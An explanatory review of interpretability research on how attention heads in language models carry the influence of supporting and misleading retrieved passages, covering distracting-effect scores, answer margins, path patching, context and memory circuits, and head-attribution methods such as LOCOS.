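# Measuring which attention pathways carry supporting and misleading evidence in language models

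## How a passage influences an answer through attention

Language models often answer questions using text in the prompt as well as what they learned in training. This is usually done through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system adds several passages to the prompt and the model uses them to write its answer. Some passages support the right answer. Others are on the same topic but lack the answer or point to a wrong one. Researchers are increasingly trying to measure how much each passage changed the answer, and through which of the model's internal connections, by altering those connections and rerunning the same prompt. The method needs access to the model's internals, so most of this research uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of it consists of preprints on models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer.

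*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, answers incorrectly even though its prompt contains the correct answer. The question was when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The first of two passages in the prompt describes how the company 4Kids brought the series to North America, where it premiered on the Fox network in September 2004 and reached Cartoon Network in April 2005, the correct answer. The second describes a later dub by Funimation, which Cartoon Network began to show on September 29, 2007. The model answered September 29, 2007.

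When a harmless passage about Asian broadcasters replaced the Funimation passage, the same model answered April 2005, so the Funimation passage clearly affected the answer. The swap doesn't show how much the 4Kids passage influenced the original answer. It may have almost outweighed the Funimation passage, or it may have had hardly any effect. The swap also doesn't show how the date 2007 reached the position where the model writes its answer. The information may have moved there directly from the date's position in the prompt, or it may have passed through other words in between.

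### Gold passages, distractors and the answer margin

The gold passage is the passage in the prompt that supports the correct answer. A distractor is a passage that does not support the correct answer and may make the model less likely to give that answer. A misleading passage is a distractor that supports one particular wrong answer; some papers call it poison. The Funimation passage is misleading in this sense even though nothing in it is false.

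Amiraz and colleagues proposed a number for how distracting a passage is. They show the model the question and that one passage, and instruct it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is then

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

so a score near 1 means that the model would go ahead and answer from a passage that cannot support an answer. The measure is cheap, because it needs only the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE" and no generated text. The Funimation passage scored 1.0 on all seven models in the study.

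Amiraz and colleagues tested whether the score is still meaningful when the right answer is also present. They put distractors beside gold passages for questions from Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset, and averaged accuracy over both orders of the two passages. Llama-3.1-8B answered 80.6% of questions correctly with the gold passage alone, 80.1% with a weak distractor added (a score below 0.2) and 73.9% with a hard one (above 0.8). The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with a hard distractor, so size alone did not prevent the drop. Across the seven models, hard distractors lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 11 percentage points.

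The distracting effect score counts any answer as distraction, so a model that ignores the instruction to abstain will score high on nearly every passage, as Falcon-3-3B did. Its inventors therefore use it to rank passages for the same question and give little weight to its absolute value. They also argue that the effect depends largely on the passage, since different models' scores correlate strongly. This holds on average, but one passage, which mentions a false belief about a Willie Nelson song in order to deny it, scored 0.04 on Llama-3.3-70B and 1.0 on two 3-billion-parameter models. The main limitation is that the score describes each passage on its own. It does not measure how two passages compete or which attention pathways carry their influence.

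For a contest the more useful quantity is the answer margin:

M = log P(wrong answer) − log P(gold answer)

where the experimenter picks the wrong answer in advance, here September 29, 2007. Higher is worse. At zero the two answers are equally likely, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the gold one by about 2.7. Ren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, define the influence of a piece of text as the margin with that text visible minus the margin with it hidden. A misleading passage that works as its name suggests has positive influence, and a useful gold passage has negative influence. The margin registers pushes too small to flip the answer, which a count of right and wrong answers would miss. Its weakness is that it tracks only two answers: if an intervention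 drives the model to some third date, the margin may barely move.

Two further terms describe what an answer depends on, rather than how far something pushed it. Evidence is necessary if hiding it changes the answer, and sufficient if the answer stays the same when only that evidence is visible. *Learning What Matters* (Allchin, 2026) applies both tests to blocks of text by preventing the rest of the model from reading a block while every other token keeps its position. It scores sufficiency against the correct answer but necessity against the model's answer with all the text visible, so a passage can be necessary for a mistake. The tests can also give different results when evidence repeats. If a prompt contains two copies of the 4Kids passage, neither is necessary, since hiding one leaves the other, but each may well be sufficient, so testing only for necessity would suggest that the model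 had used neither.

### Tokens, heads and routes

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector called the residual stream for each token position. Each layer of the model in turn adds to the residual stream at every position. The final vector at the last position determines the probabilities of the next token, which begins the answer.

Attention heads are the components that carry information between positions. A layer typically holds a few dozen of them. In the decoder models behind today's chatbots, a head can bring information only from earlier positions (or the current one), which is why the end of the prompt can draw on the passages and the passages cannot draw on the end of the prompt. Each head does two separable jobs. To settle where to look, it computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position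 it may read, and scores each pair by how well query and key match. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. To settle what to copy, the head computes a value vector at each position, and then adds up the values in proportion to the weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head at position i as

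yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the weight on position j, xⱼ is the vector at that position, and f(xⱼ) is that vector after the value transformation and the head's output transformation.

The formula shows why attention weights alone are a poor measure of influence, since a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues found this in BERT, an early transformer from Google. Its heads put very large weights on the token that separates two stretches of text, but the transformed vectors there were so short that the two factors largely cancelled out (the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69). Heads in BERT seem to attend heavily to the separator as a way of adding almost nothing to the output.

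Keys and values are separate, so an experimenter can change one without changing the other. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how models choose among equally valid numbers, keeps the keys fixed and replaces the stored values at chosen positions in two layers with values from another run. Most of the effect it studied came through the values, which are what the heads copy.

A passage can influence the answer directly or through another token. In the direct route, a head at the answer position attends to the token "2007" in the Funimation passage. In the indirect route, the last word of the question attends to the passage in an early layer, which adds the date to that word's residual stream, and the answer position attends to that word in a later layer. An experimenter who cuts only the direct route leaves the indirect one intact, and may wrongly conclude that the passage had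 little influence.

The number of possible routes is very large. If a route can stay where it is or move towards the answer at each layer, a model with L layers has C(d + L − 1, L − 1) routes from a token d positions before the answer, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For a 28-layer model, *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) gives 28 routes from the previous token and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back.

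Nearly all of those routes are probably negligible. RIFT treats the model as an electrical network in which links with higher attention weights have lower resistance, and finds the route with the lowest total resistance. From the token that held the answer, this route went directly to the answer position in 94–100% of prompts. However, the tasks were simple: the model had to retrieve a letter from a list of records or copy one word from a Wikipedia paragraph. Allchin trained small models on a harder task in which one record points to a second, the second points to a third, and the third holds the answer. These models resolved the pointers in earlier layers and at earlier positions, and in some of them the attention at the answer position missed the middle of the chain. The direct link is therefore a reasonable place to start when the model only has to copy the answer, but examining it alone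 is not enough when the model has to combine passages.

### What masking a passage does to the weights

A head's attention weights add up to 1, so more weight on one passage leaves less for the others. This complicates every experiment that hides a passage. Suppose a head at the answer position attends to three groups of tokens: a gold passage, a distractor and some filler. The numbers below are invented. The third column gives what the head would add to the answer margin if all its weight fell on that group.

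| Tokens | Attention weight | Effect on margin at full weight | Contribution | Head's total with these tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passage | 0.5 | −2 | −1.00 | +1.80 |
| Distractor | 0.3 | +3 | +0.90 | −1.43 |
| Filler | 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.125 |

With everything visible, the head adds −1.00 + 0.90 + 0 = −0.10 to the margin. The gold passage has by far the largest weight, but the head only slightly favours the gold answer because the distractor shifts the margin more per unit of weight.

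Suppose the experimenter now masks the distractor by setting its scores to minus infinity (in practice, a very large negative number). Softmax turns these scores into weights of zero, and the remaining weights grow in proportion until they add up to 1 again. The gold passage's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and the filler's from 0.2 to about 0.29. The head now adds (0.5/0.7) × (−2), or about −1.43.

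The margin has fallen by 1.33. Removing the distractor's own contribution accounts for 0.90 of this. The other 0.43 comes from attention weight that moved to the gold passage, changing its contribution from −1.00 to −1.43. Both 1.33 and 0.90 are valid measures, but only 1.33 includes the harm the distractor does by taking attention away from the gold passage. The 0.90 is just what the distractor itself added to the residual stream. Zeroing the distractor's values while leaving the attention weights unchanged would give this figure directly. Two papers could report these different figures for the same head and both call them the distractor's influence.

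In general, if a group of tokens has weight a and full-weight effect c, and the head's total is T, then the head's total with the group visible minus its total with the group masked is

a(c − T) / (1 − a)

so the result depends on how the group compares with the head's average output and not on c alone. Even the filler has a small influence by this measure, 0.025, although it contributes nothing: it dilutes a mixture that slightly favours the gold answer. Nor do the separate influences add up. They are −1.90 for the gold passage, +1.33 for the distractor and +0.025 for the filler, a sum of about −0.55, whereas the head's actual total is −0.10.

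Experiments on whole heads can also be misleading. Switching this head off would change the margin by only 0.10, so the head would look nearly inert even though it pushes the margin strongly in both directions.

This arithmetic covers only the direct effect of one head, with the rest of the model held fixed. In a real model, later layers respond nonlinearly to the changed residual stream, often through other heads that attend to the same passages.

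### The dispute over attention as explanation

Attention weights are easy to extract and display as a heatmap over the text, and researchers used them as explanations for years before anyone checked them systematically. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested them on BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text in both directions, with an attention layer on top. They compared the weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is removed, and found modest agreement. The rank correlation with gradient-based importance was about 0.37 on film reviews and 0.20 on a question-answering set built from CNN articles, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They then searched for alternative weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same prediction, and very often found them. In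 one negative film review, shifting the model's attention from "waste" to "was" left the predicted score at 0.01.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A model learns the parameters that produce its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so overwriting the weights by hand, separately for each example, breaks the connection being studied. The existence of a second explanation also does not make the first one false. They trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention, which proved harder than altering single examples. They then tested the resulting weights by fixing them in a much simpler network that treats each word in isolation. On a task of spotting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, that network had an F1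 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.753 with the original attention weights, 0.404 with uniform weights, and 0.503 with the imitator's weights. So the original weights had captured something about which words matter.

The two 2019 papers disagreed less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that most of their evidence came from recurrent networks, and that the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65 with a plain averaging encoder. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that alternative weights do exist for some tasks, and that this should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account of a prediction. Much depends on whether an explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output, or only plausible to a reader. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that anyone who wants faithful importance scores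 for input tokens should use saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose, instead of attention. Measuring how much a passage changed an answer is a question about faithfulness, and neither 2019 paper claimed that an attention weight measures how much an input was responsible for the output.

As *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes, those studies mostly concerned encoder models that classify texts. The newer evidence from decoders is mixed, but more favorable to attention than one might expect. Jin and colleagues replaced tokens in the prompt and measured how far the answer moved. Their best-route score, which uses only attention weights, had a rank correlation of 0.52–0.68 with those effects. This is respectable, since two different random replacements of the same token agreed at only 0.59–0.71. Scores that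 add up all routes did far worse, because early tokens have more routes to the answer and so score higher. One such score, attention flow, ranked the tokens exactly from first to last in 383 of 384 prompts on Qwen3 models.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) reports a related correlation, using prompts that state a false claim as the user's belief and then ask whether the user holds that belief. In all ten models, the share of attention on the claim was higher when the model answered wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. The extra attention may not cause the errors.

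Other results show cases where attention fails to identify the text that affects an answer. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) finds that the words that steered a model received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention, but suppressing the most-attended words worked poorly. Finding which of them distorted the prediction required leaving words out one at a time. Allchin gave his small models contexts in which several records have the same key and only the latest is correct. In all five models, the blocks that together held 90% of the attention included an outdated record on every example, though the answer did not depend on it. Where only one record matched the question, the most-attended block was the right one 99% of the time. Conversely, *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) finds that heads with a large effect on the answer may direct much of their attention to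 the answer options, instructions and formatting rather than the persuasive passage.

There is a more basic obstacle, which no correlation removes. A weight is always positive, and influence has a sign. A weight of 0.3 on a passage looks the same whether the passage is pulling the answer towards the truth or away from it. Ren and colleagues add a difficulty particular to sparse attention, where the model reads only selected blocks of the context: the weights shift whenever the selector discards a block, so the instrument changes along with the thing it is supposed to measure. (They also cite the 2019 exchange, including Wiegreffe and Pinter, as showing that attention explanations routinely fail tests of faithfulness, which is more than those two claimed.)

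### Four ways to intervene

The alternative is to change something inside the model and see what happens to the answer. Patching copies an internal value from one run into another. *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, for example, transplants the output of a single head from a donor run. Switching off a head removes its output or replaces it with an uninformative average, so the head passes no information from the text to the residual stream. Cutting a link sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity, so that one position can no longer attend to another. This also causes the shift in weights described above. Forcing in applies to sparse attention, where Ren and colleagues override the selector to make a chosen block visible while keeping the number of visible blocks fixed.

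## Path patching: finding the heads that read the supporting passage

Patching a head's output shows how much the answer depends on that head, but not how the effect reaches the answer, because every later layer can use the output once it is in the residual stream. Path patching limits the change to one connection, from a sender (usually an attention head) to a receiver (a later head or the model's final output). Wang and colleagues introduced it in a 2022 study of GPT-2, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of paths through a network.

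### One connection at a time

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The Varn archive is in Lisbon" and asks which city the Varn archive is in. The archive is invented, so the model can't know the answer from training. A second prompt is identical except that "Oslo" replaces "Lisbon", and each city name is a single token, so every position in one prompt matches a position in the other. The answer margin is log P(Oslo) − log P(Lisbon). Say it is −4 on the Lisbon prompt and +4 on the Oslo prompt. The experimenter suspects head 20.3 (head 3 of layer 20), which attends to the city name from the answer position. To measure its direct effect on the output, the experimenter does the following:

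1. Run the model on the Lisbon prompt and store the output of every head and every MLP. (An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each position separately, so it can't move information between positions.)
2. Run the model on the Oslo prompt, which serves as the donor run, and store the output of head 20.3 at the answer position.
3. Choose the path. Here the sender is head 20.3 and the receiver is the final output.
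4. Run the Lisbon prompt again with the sender's output from the Oslo run, while holding all other heads and MLPs at their stored Lisbon values. Only the receiver gets the changed value.
5. Compare the new margin with −4.

Suppose the new margin is −0.5. The direct path from head 20.3 to the output then accounts for a change of 3.5. If the experimenter had patched the whole activation instead, the later layers would have recomputed their outputs from the changed residual stream, and the margin might have reached +1.0, a change of 5.0. The additional 1.5 would have come through later components. To find out which ones, the experimenter can make a later head, such as 24.7, the receiver. They feed the changed output to that head alone, record what it produces, and pass the result on to the final output. The receiver can also be just the query, key or value input of head 24.7, which separates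 an effect on where the head attends from an effect on what it copies. In a real model, the separate effects rarely add up exactly to the total.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a path by writing out the network in full. A network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the residual stream, computes

y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each appearance its own label produces

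y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To patch the direct path from f₀ to the output, the experimenter replaces x₁ with the donor prompt and leaves the other three inputs unchanged. Patching the whole output of f₀ replaces both x₁ and x₃.

Path patching can also test an explanation strictly. The researcher lists the paths that should matter, feeds the donor prompt into all the others, and measures how far the model's behavior moves. The proportion explained is 1 minus the ratio of that change to the change from replacing the whole prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the test to induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. In the standard explanation, an earlier head marks each token with the token before it, so that the induction head can find the right place. In a small two-layer model, the paths in this explanation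 accounted for 28.2% of the effect of the induction heads. Adding paths in which first-layer heads attend to their own position raised the figure to 48.6%, so about half of the effect was still unexplained even though the researchers knew which heads produced it.

### Noising and denoising

Noising starts from the prompt with the evidence intact and inserts a value from a damaged prompt. Denoising starts from the damaged prompt and restores one value from the intact one. These experiments apply the previous section's tests of necessity and sufficiency to a head instead of a passage. Noising tests whether the answer needs the head, and denoising tests whether restoring the head is enough to bring the answer back.

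As with repeated passages, noising and denoising can disagree. If two heads both copy "Lisbon" and either is enough, noising one barely changes the answer, but denoising either one restores it. If the model needs both heads, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising either one alone doesn't restore it. Noising heads one at a time can therefore miss redundant heads, and denoising them one at a time can miss heads that only work together. Backup heads, which contribute more when another head stops working, can also hide the effect of noising a head if later layers are free to respond.

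The choice of donor also affects the size of the result. A head patched from the Oslo prompt stops pushing towards Lisbon and starts pushing towards Oslo. If the donor prompt has a blank where the city was, the patched head mostly stops pushing towards Lisbon, so the margin moves less. Effects measured with different donors therefore aren't directly comparable. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list several options for the donor, including another prompt from the dataset, a deliberately corrupted prompt, an average and a vector of zeros.

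### PH3 and the conflict between passage and memory

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) used path patching to study conflicts between the prompt and what a model already knows. (This is a different group from the one behind RIFT.) Each prompt states something false, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then asks about it. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly without the false statement, so an answer of "Paris" must come from memory and "Rome" from the prompt.

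To find context heads, they replaced the false capital with a token for an unknown word and recorded each head's output. They then reran the original prompt with one head's output taken from this run and all other heads held at their original outputs. A head's score is the resulting change in P(Rome) − P(Paris). To find memory heads, they replaced the country's name instead, so the prompt still contained "Rome" but no country whose capital the model could recall. Both are noising experiments. They describe freezing the other heads but don't mention the MLPs, so the measured path may run through later MLPs.

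The method, PH3, then removes selected heads, typically about 5% of the total, by setting their output to zero. Across eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, removing heads that favor the context raised the share of questions about capitals answered from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing heads that favor memory raised the share answered from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Ranking heads by gradients, which estimate a head's importance without isolating a path, usually worked less well. On LLaMA2-13B, 33.9% of answers followed the context after pruning by gradient, compared with 92.1% after pruning by path patching.

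Jin and colleagues ranked the heads on questions about capitals, then reused the ranking for official languages, countries and continents. They concluded that PH3 finds universal memory and context heads, but their results were uneven. For questions about continents, pruning in favor of memory raised LLaMA2-13B's use of memory only from 5.6% to 11.9%. Pruning OPT-1.3B in favor of the context lowered its use of the context from 80.8% to 44.1%, and more than half of its answers then matched neither source. Some of the heads that PH3 removed were evidently doing something else that the model needed. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not measure how pruning affects a model's other abilities.

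The test closest to ordinary retrieval used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, each with five retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant. Pruning 3% of heads raised recall of the correct answer from 45.6% to 52.2% on GPT-2 XL, and by an average of 4.8 percentage points across three models. The paper reports an average gain of 6.2 points, but its detailed results give that figure only for pruning combined with an instruction to use the context. The instruction alone gave a gain of 2.4 points. The improvement from pruning is useful, but it doesn't show which of the five passages the model used.

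### A circuit for answering from the passage

In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) used passages that are longer and more varied than a one-sentence prompt about a capital city, and so closer to a retrieved document. In extractive question answering, the model answers with words taken directly from the passage. The researchers looked for the circuit, the set of components and connections that produces this behavior, in Vicuna-7B, Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B, with further results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.

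They took 1,000 factual questions and had Llama-3-70B write a passage for each. They then made two versions of every passage:

- In the first, a similar but false answer replaces the true one. A passage about Vinson Massif, the highest mountain in Antarctica, places it in Africa. If the model answers "Africa", it must have used the passage.
- In the second, a dash replaces the answer. If the model answers "Antarctica", it must have used its memory.

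The model was instructed to rely strictly on the passage, so when it answered from memory, it did so despite the prompt. For the donor run, the researchers replaced the subject and answer in the passage with unrelated ones and also changed the subject of the question. For example, a passage that places the Space Needle in New York becomes one about Big Sur in California. Because the question changes too, a head can score highly for information it takes from either the question or the passage.

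Basu and colleagues patched each component at the last position of the prompt and restored all later components to their original values, which leaves only the patched component's direct effect on the output. A component's score is 1 − P(original answer) after patching, averaged over the questions. They then patched the highest-scoring components together and added more until the combined score passed a threshold. The score doesn't show which answer replaced the original one, and it is above zero even without patching if the model was less than certain of its original answer.

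For answers from the passage, patching about 10 attention heads gave a score above 0.95. Each model has roughly 1,000 heads, so about 1% of the heads carry most of the direct effect. For answers from memory, the effect was more spread out. A relatively high score required patching more than 30 heads, and MLPs mattered in all three models. MLPs had little effect on answers from the passage in Vicuna and Phi-3, but in Llama-3-8B, patching the last MLP alone gave a score of 0.9. An MLP can't take information directly from the passage, so this one probably processed information that heads had already brought to the answer position.

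Basu and colleagues describe the overlap between the context and memory circuits as low. Their lists of heads show more overlap than that suggests:

| Model | Heads in context circuit | Heads in memory circuit | Heads in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 14 | 30 | 3 |
| Phi-3 | 14 | 55 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14 | 83 | 6 |

If the two lists were unrelated, they would share about one head at most. In Llama-3-8B, head 31.7 ranks third in the context list and first in the memory list. It and two of the other shared heads are in the last layer, and all three may help to produce an answer wherever it came from. The circuits clearly differ, but the heads do not divide neatly into one group that uses the passage and another that uses memory.

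The context circuit was stable within this type of task. Using 200 questions instead of 1,000 gave the same Llama-3-8B heads in nearly the same order, and separate analyses for countries, capitals and languages gave almost the same list. When the researchers removed the circuit's direct connections to the output, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.12 on NQ-Swap, a dataset of real questions whose passages contain substituted answers. Removing a random circuit lowered accuracy less. They identified the memory circuit using 800 questions, and removing it on 200 others lowered accuracy from 0.72 to 0.21.

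They could also change which source a model used. For questions the model had answered from memory, they increased attention to the replacement answer in the passage, in three of the layers most important for using the context. The model then followed the passage on 92% of these questions. Switching off the main memory MLPs instead made it follow the passage on 68%.

All these results concern direct effects on the output. When the researchers looked for components that feed into the main circuit in Llama-3-8B, they found a set with a combined score of 0.71 but no practical use for it. The circuit therefore covers the last step of the route, where heads bring an answer to the final position, but does not explain how earlier layers matched the question to the right part of the passage.

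### Attributing an answer with one head

Some heads in the context circuit concentrate almost all their attention on the answer in the passage. Basu and colleagues used this to build AttnAttrib, a method for finding the source of an answer. As the model generates each token of its answer, AttnAttrib records the sentence with the highest attention value from one such head, then ranks the recorded sentences at the end. The method needs no extra run of the model.

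The researchers compared AttnAttrib with four alternatives: asking the model to cite its source as it answers, asking it afterwards, choosing the sentence most similar to the answer, and using gradients. AttnAttrib did better across their extractive datasets. On simple questions from HotpotQA, its F1 score was about 20% higher than those of the other methods. Removing its top-ranked sentences also changed the probability of the model's original response more than removing those ranked highest by the other methods. This is better evidence of influence than agreement with human labels.

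Performance falls when the answer isn't a phrase in the text. For questions that require combining facts, the F1 score on Llama-3-8B dropped from 0.59 with one step to 0.43 with five. On yes-or-no comparison questions, where the passage contains no "yes" for the head to attend to, F1 was 0.14, but it rose to 0.48 when the model also had to write out supporting text.

A more serious problem is that even when the model answers from memory rather than from the passage, the head still attends strongly to the place in the passage where the answer should be. Basu and colleagues used this by adding the attributed sentence to the prompt, which improved accuracy by up to 9%. But the head's attention can identify where the passage gives an answer without showing that the model relied on it. In Llama-3-8B, head 17.24, one of the two heads they present as attending cleanly to the answer, also appears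 in the memory circuit.

### What the reproductions confirmed

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) comes close to suggesting that heads that favor memory over the prompt could serve as a defense against false passages. Its prompts state a falsehood and then repeat the start of the sentence, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention to the false word in two GPT-2 heads and three Pythia-6.9B heads. These heads work against copying, so the extra attention made "Apple" more likely, and the share of factual answers rose to about 50% in both models.

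In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) reran these experiments and confirmed the main effect. It persisted when they changed the opening word or the sentence structure, and changing randomly chosen heads did not reproduce it. The best multiplier for GPT-2 was 10, not the reported 5, although 5 was nearly as good. With much larger multipliers, the model began to give answers that were neither the fact nor the falsehood.

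Campregher and colleagues conclude that the heads discourage copying in general, not only the copying of false information. When the prompt contained a true statement, strengthening the same heads also suppressed the true answer. Strengthening them would therefore reduce the influence of a gold passage as well as a misleading one. The effect of a head also depended on the subject of the question, more so in the larger model. This differs from the stable circuit that Basu and colleagues reported, perhaps because that circuit consists mostly of heads that copy from the passage, while these heads oppose copying.

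In a second reproduction, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found that the correct answer was the top prediction for 9,137 of 10,000 prompts for Pythia-6.9B but only 5,179 of 10,000 for GPT-2. Ortu and colleagues had said that each model could correctly answer every question in its dataset. In some categories, the subject of the sentence also revealed the answer. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues filtered the prompts again and still reproduced the main findings on both models, but the intervention didn't work in subject areas with few examples in the original dataset.

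The pattern was much weaker on Llama 3.1 8B. Many heads contributed a little to the factual answer, and only one, head 27.20, strongly favored the false answer in the prompt. The top context head that Basu and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B is also 27.20. With about 1,000 heads in the model, the match is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't prove that the two heads do the same job, because the model releases and the methods differ.

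### Heads that don't copy the word they attend to

The experiments so far mostly involve answers that appear word for word in the prompt. Researchers use the term "retrieval heads" for heads that fetch such information from a long context. In the usual test, from Wu and colleagues (2025), the model is asked about a short statement, called the needle, hidden in a long text. A head gets credit when the token it attends to most is inside the needle and matches the token the model generates next.

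Wu's test misses heads that attend to one word and contribute another. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives an example in which the answer to a question is a character called Yuki but the relevant clue is "Eiffel Tower". A head at the answer position may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and add information in favor of "Yuki" to the residual stream, because an earlier layer can already have copied the name to the "Eiffel Tower" position. The test gives this head no credit because the two tokens differ. The top head's mean score fell from 0.97 on ordinary needle questions to 0.03 on NoLiMa, a benchmark designed so that questions share few words with the needle.

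The new method, LOCOS, measures what a head writes. The previous section gave the contribution of position j to a head's output as αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), the attention weight multiplied by the transformed vector. LOCOS calculates how far this contribution raises the score of the correct answer token y:

φⱼ = u_y · αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where u_y is the vector that the model uses to turn its final residual stream into a score for y. In an illustration from the paper, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but writes nothing in favor of "Yuki", so φ is about zero. Another gives it a weight of only 0.08 but has a φ of 1.3. Ranking heads by attention would select the first one, which has no effect on the answer.

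LOCOS then sums φ over the needle and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the remaining text. In a second illustration, a 12-token needle contributes 4.7 to the answer and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the head's score is about 4.5. The subtraction removes any constant preference for a token. It also makes the score a measure of how concentrated the head's contribution is in the needle, so a head can score highly even when most of its support for the answer comes from the rest of the text.

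Since LOCOS only calculates a projection, Gema and colleagues checked it by disabling heads. They replaced a head's query with its average over 50 prompts, so that where the head attended no longer depended on the text. They measured answers on 800 other NoLiMa prompts with ROUGE-L, which scores overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Heads disabled | Chosen by LOCOS | Chosen by Wu's test on ordinary needles |
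|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.401 | 0.401 |
| 5 | 0.321 | 0.406 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.292 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Across six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, disabling 50 LOCOS heads reduced the score almost to zero in five and to about 0.08 in Qwen3-32B. The models could still do arithmetic and recall facts from training about as well as before, so the damage was mainly to their ability to use the prompt. Five of the six models also did worse on ordinary needle questions, which don't require a paraphrase, but the drop was smaller.

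When Gema and colleagues disabled heads that supported the answer just as strongly but mainly from outside the needle, the score hardly changed. The drop from disabling the heads LOCOS selects is therefore not just a circular result of choosing heads that support the answer. They also tried a version of LOCOS that uses the same subtraction but only counts attention weights. It was less effective on three models, about equal on two, and more effective on Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads it selected reduced the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Counting what heads write therefore makes the method more reliable across models, but some of its advantage over Wu's test comes from the subtraction.

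The LOCOS heads also mattered on tasks that the researchers had not used to find them. Disabling 50 of them in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a story. In Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1, the heads from Wu's test mattered more for MuSiQue than the LOCOS heads did. Answering MuSiQue questions probably requires both literal copying and paraphrase.

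Gema and colleagues compared LOCOS with activation patching on two models. The two methods' top-ten lists shared only two heads on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. They therefore advise treating the LOCOS heads as important as a group, without assuming that each head is important on its own. LOCOS also favors heads in late layers, because it measures only the direct path to the output and these heads' output has fewer layers left to pass through.

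In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about attention scores by a different method. They traced the model's output backwards to estimate how much each head contributed, and compared questions answered from a passage with questions answered from memory. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 20 of the heads they identified reduced recall about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by attention. They also found that some of the heads that use the prompt process the instructions, while others copy the answer. So even a large drop in performance after removing a head doesn't show that the head was reading the passage.

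### From memory against passage to passage against passage

None of these methods yet distinguishes a gold passage from a misleading one. The context heads in PH3 are those that carry the false capital, and Basu and colleagues found their context circuit using passages that place Vinson Massif in Africa. Kahardipraja and colleagues also used false passages to identify the heads that rely on the prompt. False passages work well for this because a false answer can only have come from the passage. But the same circuit transmits true answers when the passage is true, so switching it off would remove the influence of both kinds of passage.

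In one experiment, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL a prompt with a sentence stating a country's correct capital, followed by a sentence stating a false one. The model chose the correct capital 97.6% of the time. By blocking attention to different parts of the prompt, they found that with this prompt the model copied the answer from the first sentence instead of recalling it from the country's name. However, the correct sentence also matched what the model had already learned in training, so the experiment can't show whether the model would choose the answer in the better-supported passage without that prior learning. The order of the sentences may also have affected the result.

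LOCOS has a related limitation. It compares the needle with the rest of the text, so a head's score falls if a distractor elsewhere also supports the answer token. The score also measures support only for the correct answer, not how strongly the same head supports a wrong one.

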